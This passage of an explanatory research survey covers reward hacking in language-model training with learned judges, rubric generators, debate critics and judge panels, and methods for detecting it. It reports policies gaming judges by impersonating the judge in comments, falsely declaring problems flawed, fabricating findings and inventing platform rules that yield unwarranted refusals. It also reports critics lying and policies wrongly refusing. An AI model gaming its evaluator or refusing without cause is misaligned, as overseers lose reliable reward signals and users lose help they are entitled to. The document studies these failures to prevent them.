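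On six tests of judging, the generator trained with both rewards averaged 58.1% accuracy, compared with 56.9% without the anchor reward and 52.7% without the separation reward. The anchors made surprisingly little difference, probably because Qwen3-8B could already judge answers reasonably well and training was too short to erase that ability. A generator trained over many rounds might still need them.

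The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.5% to 67.1%. A policy trained with fixed rubrics reached 58.5%, even though a model with 235 billion parameters had written them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the comparisons, and the advantage also appeared when GPT-4.1 scored the same answers. Neither model supplied rewards during training, so this is a fairly independent check, but both are language models, and the policy might have learned to write answers that language models overrate.

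Tencent also used the method to train a larger model for AI answers in WeChat's search engine. In a live test, people searched more, spent more time and gave more signs of approval than with the previous model. Tencent published no figures, and time spent is only a proxy for how useful the answers are.

A second round tested the effect of updating the judge by training one copy of the improved policy with the old generator and another with a generator updated on that policy's answers. The updated generator produced larger gains on all four writing benchmarks. Extra training on the original policy's answers could make the generator worse, so the benefit came from the newer answers and not just from more training. The experiment stopped after two rounds, which was too soon to show whether the judge and policy would eventually drift. Policy training took about three times as many GPU-hours as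 training with a simple rule-based reward.

### EvoRubrics and shared drift

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang et al., 2026) updates the policy and the rubric generator in the same training step. Both use the same Qwen3 base model, each with its own small set of trainable weights. The generator receives only the question, so it can't tailor criteria to particular answers. It writes several rubrics, a frozen DeepSeek-V3.2 applies each one to every answer, and an answer's reward is its average score across the rubrics. Averaging makes the reward less dependent on any one poor rubric.

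The generator's reward has four equally weighted parts:

- how widely a rubric's scores spread across the answers;
- how different its criteria are from one another;
- how closely the rubric resembles an existing one for the same question;
- how much the policy's answers improve, according to the existing rubric, when the policy revises them using the new one.

As in DynamicRubric, reversing all the scores leaves their spread unchanged. The existing rubrics, which physicians wrote for HealthBench, set the direction. Ding and colleagues also tried a version without the physicians' rubrics, which kept the first two parts of the reward and measured improvement with the generator's own rubric.

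The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter policy. All the reinforcement learning runs started from the version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers. MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10, and the other columns are percentages.

| Policy | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | MT-Bench, first turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.5 | 56.0 | 7.82 | 47.8 |
| After imitation | 23.8 | 45.7 | 7.50 | 38.8 |
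| Fixed physician rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 | 6.04 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 7.74 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without anchors | 34.0 | 41.7 | 6.55 | 34.5 |

Without anchors, the policy still improved on HealthBench, which resembles its training data, but fell below its starting point on the other three benchmarks. These declines suggest that the policy and generator drifted together towards a narrow standard for a good answer, although Ding and colleagues describe this version as evidence that the two can improve each other without outside supervision.

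The generator's results are consistent with drift. The generator without anchors was better at judging safety than the anchored one (53.8% compared with 35.0%) but worse at judging instruction following (45.2% compared with 59.7%). The researchers think it moved towards the safety concerns common in medical questions. They also warn that a policy and generator built on the same model could amplify each other's biases.

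Measuring improvement with the generator's own rubric may encourage this, because the easiest criteria to satisfy in a revision are often superficial. For example, if one criterion were a closing summary, the measured improvement would be large as soon as the policy added one.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the answers both during training and in the final tests, so these results lack an independent evaluator. A policy that had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3.2's mistakes could have scored higher on every benchmark. Each experiment also ran only once.

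### Learning from reference answers

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) describes Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), which uses good answers to train the judge, without rankings or rubrics. The judge receives a question and one answer, and classifies the answer as coming from a reference set or from the policy. The policy's reward is the probability the judge assigns to the reference set. RAL trains the judge with supervised learning and the policy with GRPO.

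This arrangement makes an exploit less profitable as it spreads. Suppose the judge trains on equal numbers of reference and policy answers. If a feature appears in a share *a* of the reference answers and a share *b* of the policy's, an ideal judge that relied on that feature alone would give an answer containing it a score of

$$D = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose 10% of the reference answers open with "Certainly". While only 2% of the policy's answers do, the reward for that opening is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.02), or about 0.83. If the policy starts using it in 60% of its answers, the updated judge lowers the reward to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.60), or about 0.14, whereas a frozen judge would still give about 0.83.

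Bou and colleagues first tested RAL on tasks that a program could check. They did not use the program's results in training, so the checks were independent of the judge.

| Task | Trained with the exact checker | RAL, smaller judge | RAL, larger judge | Imitating the reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 93.8% | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 0.5% |
| Arithmetic puzzles in code | 85.8% | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 44.9% |
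| Chemical formulas | 67.9% | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 94.5% |

With a large enough judge, RAL matched or beat training with the exact checker, although it trained for longer. It may also have benefited from graded scores, because the judge, unlike the checker, can score a near miss above a wild guess when every answer in a group is wrong. For chemical formulas, simple imitation worked better than either method.

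The next task was to write abstracts for research papers. All the reference abstracts were biomedical, but the policy wasn't told this. For comparison, a second policy trained with a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was shown each generated abstract beside a real one and asked to pick the real one. The judge was told that the real papers were biomedical. The second policy's reward kept rising, but by the end 125 of its 128 sampled abstracts were about microplastics and Pacific oysters. With RAL, nearly all the abstracts became biomedical, and their topics stayed about as varied as before training.

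The two judges differed in size, training and inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating. Still, a judge that had kept learning could easily have recognised the oyster abstracts.

Joint training can be unstable. If the judge improves too quickly, it recognises every policy answer and scores them all near zero, leaving the policy little to learn from. Bou and colleagues therefore skipped the judge's update when its recent accuracy was above a threshold, but limited the number of consecutive skips. For their hardest task, they also mixed older policy answers into the judge's training data so that it would keep detecting earlier tricks. A second, slower-changing copy of the judge supplied the rewards, which kept them from jumping after each update. Even so, the policy's performance repeatedly dropped and recovered.

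That task was to write an abstract for a US National Institutes of Health grant application from its title alone. Evaluators saw a real abstract beside a generated one and had to identify the generated one, so guessing would make them wrong 50% of the time. The RAL policy fooled people who had or were studying for biomedical doctorates 55% of the time, up from 44% before training. Three frontier models fooled them 21–37% of the time. Five outside language models were harder to fool as evaluators, but RAL fooled them 35% of the time, and no other model tested fooled them more than 4% of the time.

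This is the most independent evaluation of the three joint methods, but it measures resemblance rather than quality. Real applications often describe preliminary findings, and the trained policy learned to describe them too, though it must have invented them because it had only a title to work from. A judge that rewards resemblance to good answers will reward such fabrication unless it can check the facts. RAL also does little to reward the policy for surpassing its references, because an answer better than all of them would be a sign that the policy wrote it.

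### Policies that shape their future judge

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) focuses on the feedback loop that retraining creates. The policy's answers become the reward model's next training data, so each policy update also affects later rewards. Ordinary training ignores this effect and treats the current reward model as fixed.

In a failure called alignment collapse, the policy exploits a flaw in the reward model, the next reward model trains on the resulting answers, and the flaw can persist or grow even if the labels are correct. In small simulations, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Such a model may fit the policy's latest answers only by becoming less accurate on others, which gives the policy new errors to exploit.

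Gauthier and colleagues calculate how the policy's reward would change if training took this influence into account. The exact formula is too expensive for a large model. Their simplified version, called foresighted policy optimization (FPO), replaces the reward *r* with

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\,\big(r(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where *U* is the answer's true quality and γ sets the strength of the correction. The last factor, the squared size of the score's gradient, measures how far a training step on this answer would move the answer's own score. The correction thus penalises overrated answers, especially those whose scores retraining would soon lower.

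Suppose γ times the last factor is 0.5. An answer with a score of 0.9 and a true quality of 0.4 gets 0.9 − 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4), or 0.65. An answer whose score and true quality are both 0.8 stays at 0.8, so the policy now learns to prefer the better answer.

Nobody knows *U* during training, and a developer who did could use it as the reward. A second version, called lookahead, instead estimates the error from the two most recent reward models. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, lookahead treats the answer as still overrated.

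The experiments tested both versions on a policy with a billion parameters and a small scalar reward model, using a frozen Llama model in place of human labellers. An independent evaluator, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Comparison with ordinary iterative training | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
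| FPO using the labeller's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 |
| Lookahead FPO | 242 | 201 | 374 |

The first result is clear but not very practical, because this version consulted the labeller each time it chose an answer to reinforce, which ordinary training didn't do. The lookahead version doesn't need the labeller for this, but its advantage is small. The published *p*-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which checks only whether the lookahead version was better. A two-sided test would give about 0.057, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The published test also accounts only for variation between questions, not between training runs.

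The remedy depends on the labels used for retraining. In the full theory, an answer earns a bonus if training on it would make future reward models give the policy higher scores. With accurate labels, overrated answers don't earn this bonus, because retraining lowers their scores. In RLAIF, the labels come from another model. If those labels treated an invented platform rule as real, retraining would raise the refusal's score, and the bonus would reward the policy for writing more such refusals.

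## Helping the judge with critics and panels

Retraining can't repair a judge if the labels come from models that miss the same errors. This is a particular danger when the policy is better at the task than the judge. This mismatch may become common, because developers can use one generation of models to judge the training of the next. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes this as a natural way for AI development to proceed.

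A weak judge can still check a specific claim. Confirming that 17 × 24 isn't 418 is much easier than finding that error on the third page of a solution. A second model can point out the error, which is the idea behind debate. Several judges can also vote instead, in the hope that their weaknesses differ.

### How debate training works

In debate, two models argue before a judge, and training rewards the one that convinces it. The idea dates from 2018, but most later experiments tested only whether hearing a debate helps a judge decide. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) did train debaters, using reading-comprehension questions, and sometimes assigned them the wrong answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the policy write its own solutions and measured whether the solutions improved.

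The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model after supervised fine-tuning, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with frozen weights. The problems resembled competition problems for strong school mathematicians. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it. Each problem had a reference answer, which the researchers used to measure accuracy but not to compute the reward.

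Each debate has four steps:

1. The policy, acting as the solver, reasons privately and then writes a solution.
2. A copy of the policy, acting as the critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times.
4. The solver's reward *r* is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

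If six of the eight votes favour the solver, the solver gets a reward of 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The two roles share the same weights, and each gets about half of every training batch. All eight votes come from one judge, so averaging them reduces chance variation in its verdicts but doesn't correct the mistakes it makes every time.

A critic can widen the gap in reward between a correct solution and a persuasive wrong one. Suppose the correct solution wins seven of the eight votes and the wrong one wins six, so the correct solution earns only 0.125 more. If a critic points out the slip in the wrong solution, that solution might win only two votes. The critic's quibbles might also cost the correct solution one vote. The difference is then 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5, so training favours the correct solution four times as strongly.

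In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first answer matters once training ends. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic may lie, as long as the solver's answers end up correct.

### Accuracy at the peak and afterwards

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
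|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

With the unrounded figures, the share of the gap that debate recovered is

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

This share is less certain than it looks because only one run used true answers, compared with three that used the judge alone and four that added a critic. If the run with true answers had peaked one percentage point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent.

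The more important difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less reliable. Adding a critic kept accuracy near its peak, and the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

Kenton and colleagues needed the answer key to find these peaks. A developer training a policy to write research plans would have no answer key and would see only a rising reward, which doesn't show when to stop. On tasks like these, steady accuracy is more useful than a peak two points higher that the developer can't locate, because stopping too late does little harm when accuracy holds steady.

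The solver's behaviour explains much of the difference. When trained with the judge alone, it learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained these comments, and by 60% nearly all did. It also declared problems flawed and used authoritative language, while the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the solver didn't develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

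Tricks like these can spread quickly because they work on almost any problem. When Kenton and colleagues used only a fifth of the training data, the policy trained on true answers did much better on training problems than on new ones. The gap in reward was much smaller for the policy trained with the judge alone. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics does.

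Other ways of helping the judge failed. Showing it two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge chose partly on qualities other than correctness. Requiring short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse.

### Weaker judges and longer debates

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver exploited this judge much sooner. A critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver rebut the critique slowed it further. With both, the weakened judge trained a policy nearly as accurate as the one the normal judge trained with a critic alone. In preliminary runs, a rebuttal did not help the normal judge, probably because the critic already kept its verdicts reliable.

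Weakening the judge also widens the gap between judge and policy, so this test can't show whether the weaker judge or the wider gap speeds up hacking. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) addresses this question, and its one test with a judge smaller than the policy found no effect of the gap. But that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy and came from another model family, so the question remains open.

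The debates were less impressive than the results. In debates with the weakened judge, the critic's arguments often contained made-up quotations or false claims that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's rebuttals contained bold type, capitals and accusations. Even so, the judge focused more on mathematical details when its input included a rebuttal, and the solver's first answers improved.

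### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic's reward also comes from the judge, so the critic can exploit the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. When the critic wins every vote, the solver's rewards are all equal, so the solver learns nothing from them.

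Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing them more the further they ran over. All three limits gave similar accuracy, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

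The prompt restrained the critic much less than the word limit did. The prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions, which the critic often followed early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding earned it less reward. The rewards also led a solver to ignore a prompt to give wrong answers, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as the other solvers.

The critic seems to have been better at judging solutions than at persuading the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and used true answers to train the critic. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when its reward depended on its own verdict, but it improved only slowly when the reward depended on bringing the judge to the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear reward, or it may have changed its verdict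 too rarely.

Kenton and colleagues discuss another team's experiment that also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. A solver can improve even with such a judge, because a judge that accepts only 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones still has a positive *J* of 0.2.

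Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's policy could already solve most of its problems, and its judging was near its ceiling, which they think led that team to limit the policy's reasoning to 768 tokens. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both solving and criticising had room to improve. Their explanation is plausible, since a critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find and can gain more by inventing some. But the projects also used different models and debate formats, and the DeepMind critic exploited its judge too until the word limits stopped it.

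### What makes a critic useful

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested critics without training them. They paired five stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic made the judge clearly more accurate in three pairs and had no effect in two.

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to read. It took the critic's disagreement as evidence without verifying it. Five pairs can't establish a general rule, but developers could test both conditions before starting an expensive training run.

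Where critics helped, they mainly reduced false positives, which do more harm in training than false negatives. The false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the false negative rate stayed roughly the same. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, although the debaters in these tests had not been trained to use them.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment simulated training by generating 50 solutions per problem and 50 critiques per solution, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no detectable further gain.

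Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than the judge alone, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the solver. The results may conflict because selection from a fixed pool applies much less pressure than training. A solver may need many updates to learn what a fixed critic always misses, as it does with a frozen judge. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 problems in its main tests, too few to detect a small benefit.

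### From mathematics to open-ended tasks

In mathematics, researchers can compare a judge's scores with a hidden answer key to measure whether debate keeps those scores in line with actual quality. This comparison is more reliable than those in many other experiments, where the reference evaluator can miss the same errors as the judge. These results are therefore good evidence that a critic can protect a weaker judge when the critic can point to errors and the judge can check them.

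Many open-ended tasks offer less to check. If a critic calls a letter of condolence cold, no calculation can settle it, and the judge may prefer whoever writes more persuasively. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to distinguish from sound ones on such tasks. Other open-ended answers contain checkable claims. A critic might point out that the user never mentioned a supposed platform rule, or that a medical answer omits a dangerous side effect, but these experiments didn't test such cases.

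The mathematics tests may have been unusually hard in one respect, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Finding a faulty step wasn't enough, since a solution can contain an error and still reach the right number. The judge might have to solve the problem itself to check the answer.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest testing debate on open-ended tasks with a stronger language model instead of the answer key. That would be a weaker test, because policies in the Meta and Yale experiments learned to deceive such a model.

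### When judges make the same mistakes

A panel replaces the single judge with several, in the hope that an answer that fools one won't fool the rest. Suppose each judge accepts 20% of bad answers, and the panel accepts an answer if most of its members do. If the judges err independently, a panel of nine accepts only 2% of bad answers.

Now suppose that 10% of bad answers contain a trick that fools every judge. On the remaining answers, each judge errs independently about 11% of the time, so its overall error rate is still 20%.

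| Number of judges | Bad answers accepted, independent errors | Bad answers accepted, one shared trick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |

With the shared trick, adding more judges cannot bring the rate below 10%, and the rate would rise during training as the policy learned to use the trick.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this affects real panels. The panel contained nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, all now superseded. In three of the four tests, the judges decided how two sentences are related or which of two explanations is more plausible, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The fourth test used answer pairs from RewardBench.

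If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

In the main test the correlation φ was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18, independent ones. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

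| Test | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence relations (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence relations (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Plausible explanations (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Answer pairs (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

A developer without correct answers wouldn't know which single judge was best, so a panel might still be a reasonable choice. But agreement within the panel is weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. In the main test, when all the judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

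Choosing judges from different companies didn't make their votes independent. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families, and a panel with one judge per family was worth only 1.93 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the value of the full panel to 1.94 votes. Standard methods for weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent judges, apart from one unstable method that did better on RewardBench but worse than a simple majority elsewhere. These were all classification tasks, so the correlation between judges may differ for essays or long reports.

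### What disagreement can reveal

Developers might hope to spot bad rewards by looking for answers on which the judges disagree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this works for only some errors. In a simple version of their model, judge *j* gives an answer the score

$$r_j = q + c + u_j$$

where *q* is the answer's quality, *c* is an error that all the judges share and *u*_j is the judge's own error. With *J* judges whose errors are independent apart from *c*, the variance of the average error and the expected disagreement are

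$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \mathbb{E}[D]=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Adding judges reduces the effect of their individual errors but not of the error they share. The shared error also doesn't affect how much the judges disagree. For example, three judges might score an answer 7, 8 and 9 if its quality is 8 and they have no shared error, or if its quality is 5 and they have a shared error of 3. Afrin and Shihab prove that developers can't detect a shared error from judges' scores without further assumptions or some outside measure of quality.

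They also calculate how much a search for high scores can exploit these errors. If a developer draws *K* answers and picks the one with the highest average score, that score overstates the answer's quality by at most about

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)\,\log K}$$

on average, assuming that extreme errors are no more common than in a bell curve. If the shared and individual errors have equal variance, going from one judge to nine lowers this limit by only about a quarter. The result covers choosing from a set of answers, not reinforcement learning, where the errors may change along with the policy.

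### Panels that supply the reward

Several experiments have used a panel's verdicts as the training reward instead of keeping the panel as an outside check. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on grade-school mathematics. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. After much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise.

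Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and three frozen models from other families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed. The policy had again learned formulaic answers that most of the evaluators accepted. With a single evaluator, these answers had included empty assurances like "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

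Showing the single evaluator the true answer on 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse. The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few were enough. A wrong answer receives a reward of −6.9 if the evaluator gives it a 0.1% chance of being correct, but −0.1 if the evaluator gives it a 90% chance. A trick that fails on the few problems with known answers can therefore lead to a large penalty. The evaluators were small, and the task was simple enough to have exact answers, but the result fits the theory that an outside measure of quality can catch errors that additional judges would miss.

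Yue and Vance found a similar limit in their experiments on the capitals of former states. A strict majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct training answers, and the trained policies then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known. The vote couldn't correct the error because most of the judges shared it.

Panels have a better chance against errors that only some judges make. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), two judges score each answer against a rubric, and training ignores answers on which they strongly disagree. Suppose the judges give four answers these ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

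| Answer | First judge | Second judge | Average | Reward after dropping disputed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.50 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.00 |
| D | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2.83 |

The group's average is 3.0, so simple averaging would reinforce D even though only one judge rated it highly. Liu and colleagues instead drop any answer whose ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, such as 30% (1.2 points). They replace its reward with the average reward of the remaining answers, here 2.83, which makes its advantage zero.

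They also give more weight to more confident judges. The weight is 1 / (1 + *v*), where *v* is the variance of the probabilities that a judge assigns to the possible ratings. A judge certain of a 4 has a weight of 1. A judge split evenly between 2 and 4 has an average rating of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is then (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5, or about 3.67, instead of the unweighted average of 3.5.

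The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
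| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Neither averaging nor weighting beat the best single judge. Dropping disputed answers raised the score for both pairs, although for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair it removed only about 5% of answers.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because the results were very sensitive to the threshold. On a smaller set of 1,000 questions, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 when no answers were dropped and 0.330 with a threshold of 30%, but only 0.273 with a threshold of 35%, which dropped about 2% of answers. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would do more harm than dropping none or 5%, so chance differences between training runs may partly explain the result. On graduate-level science questions, which have definite answers, the best panel scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that wasn't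 statistically significant.

GPT-4o-mini supplied some of the rewards and also graded the HealthBench answers, but the best panel still ranked first when a model from another family regraded them. HealthBench's rubrics mostly reward answers for including more content, and neither grader would necessarily detect this weakness.

Dropping disputed answers can also remove useful warnings. If one judge detects a dangerous dose that the other misses, the answer is disputed, so it is dropped without a penalty. Liu and colleagues recommend separate safety checks for policies trained this way. An answer that both judges wrongly approve isn't disputed, so training still reinforces it.

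## Detecting exploitation and limiting it during training

Hardening, retraining, critics and panels all reduce the errors that a policy can exploit, but none removes every error. If training runs long enough, the policy may find a remaining one, so developers also need ways to detect exploitation and limit it.

### Watching a reference score

The clearest sign of exploitation is a proxy reward that keeps rising while a reference evaluator's scores level off or fall. To look for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of models grade answers to 300 test questions at every check. This takes a lot of computation because each model must apply every criterion to every answer.

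*EvalStop* (2026) automates the comparison for platforms that run many training jobs on shared computers. It stops a job when scores on outside tests suggest that the policy is exploiting its reward. In a simulated mix of exploited and healthy runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were exploited, and it flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs. Two simpler rules, stopping at a fixed point and stopping when the training loss plateaued, either flagged far too many healthy runs or caught only half as many exploited ones. Nobody has yet tested EvalStop on logs from real training.

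This kind of comparison misses errors that the judge and the reference share. In the Meta and Yale experiments, for example, both evaluators accepted invented platform rules.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal in the policy's own probabilities, which needs no outside judge. It compares how the policy writes when it can see the rubric with how it writes when it can't. During training only the judge sees the rubric, but at each check the researchers put it in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of the 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the same policy found each of those answers with the rubric in its instructions and without it. The self-internalization gap is the average difference:

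$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij})-\ell^{\text{cond}}(o_{ij})\big]$$

Here *o*_ij is the *j*th answer to question *i*, *n* is 300 and *K* is 10. The two ℓ terms are the answer's average log-probability per token, first with the question alone and then with the rubric added. The gap is normally negative, because the policy wrote these answers with the rubric in its prompt. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3, and a typical token is about 74% as probable without the rubric as with it. If training narrows the gap to −0.1, that figure rises to about 90%, which means the policy now writes much the same way without the rubric as it would with it.

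This is a useful target because the policy writes well when it is given the rubric. Throughout training with the weak judge, the panel scored medical answers written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83, while the policy's answers without the rubric peaked at 0.38. A policy that is learning to meet the rubric's criteria should move towards the answers written with it, but one that is learning to fool the judge would not necessarily do so.

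The gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97 in all four main runs. Two quantities that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peak is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end. With the weak medical judge, the gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the 7B and 14B policies and 75 steps apart for the 32B policy. Longer answers don't explain the pattern, since answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

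The method requires a rubric, access to the policy's probabilities and 3,000 sampled answers per check. It can't detect anything that the rubric leaves out. With the strong medical judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint. But when the panel judged without the rubric, it rated that checkpoint's answers worse than the original model's.

### An agent that reads training logs

Comparing answers from early and late in training can also reveal exploitation. Wang and colleagues built a language model agent to do this and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which the policy had exploited a planted bias. The agent received the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from each training step, but not the separate rubric score that would have revealed the bias. In successful cases, it sampled answers from across the run, guessed at a shortcut, measured how common the shortcut was at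 different steps, and then searched more closely around the steps where it became more common.

| Task and planted bias | Exploitation begins (range) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Health, reassuring closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, three-part format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
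| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The ranges show how the starting step varies with the thresholds that define it. The agent's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Four fell within the range, and the other two were five and six steps early. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs were less accurate, and one put the start of self-praise on the health task 302 steps too early. A simpler monitor that judged sampled steps in isolation missed three of the six cases. One analysis by the agent cost about five cents.

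Its explanations were less reliable than its dates. On the health task, for example, it cited the right phrase as evidence but attributed the bias towards particular words to growing length. A developer who relied on that explanation might fix the wrong flaw.

All six runs contained exploitation, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. The agent also worked on complete logs after training had ended, when the late answers made the shortcut obvious. It would have less evidence partway through training. Each run had a single bias that left visible traces in the text. Wang and colleagues say that detecting subtler exploitation may require an outside evaluation or a human reader. A false medical claim in a normal-looking answer would be one example.

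### Penalising distance from the starting model

The most common brake is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where π is the policy, π_ref is usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The idea is that the judge is most reliable on answers like those the starting model writes.

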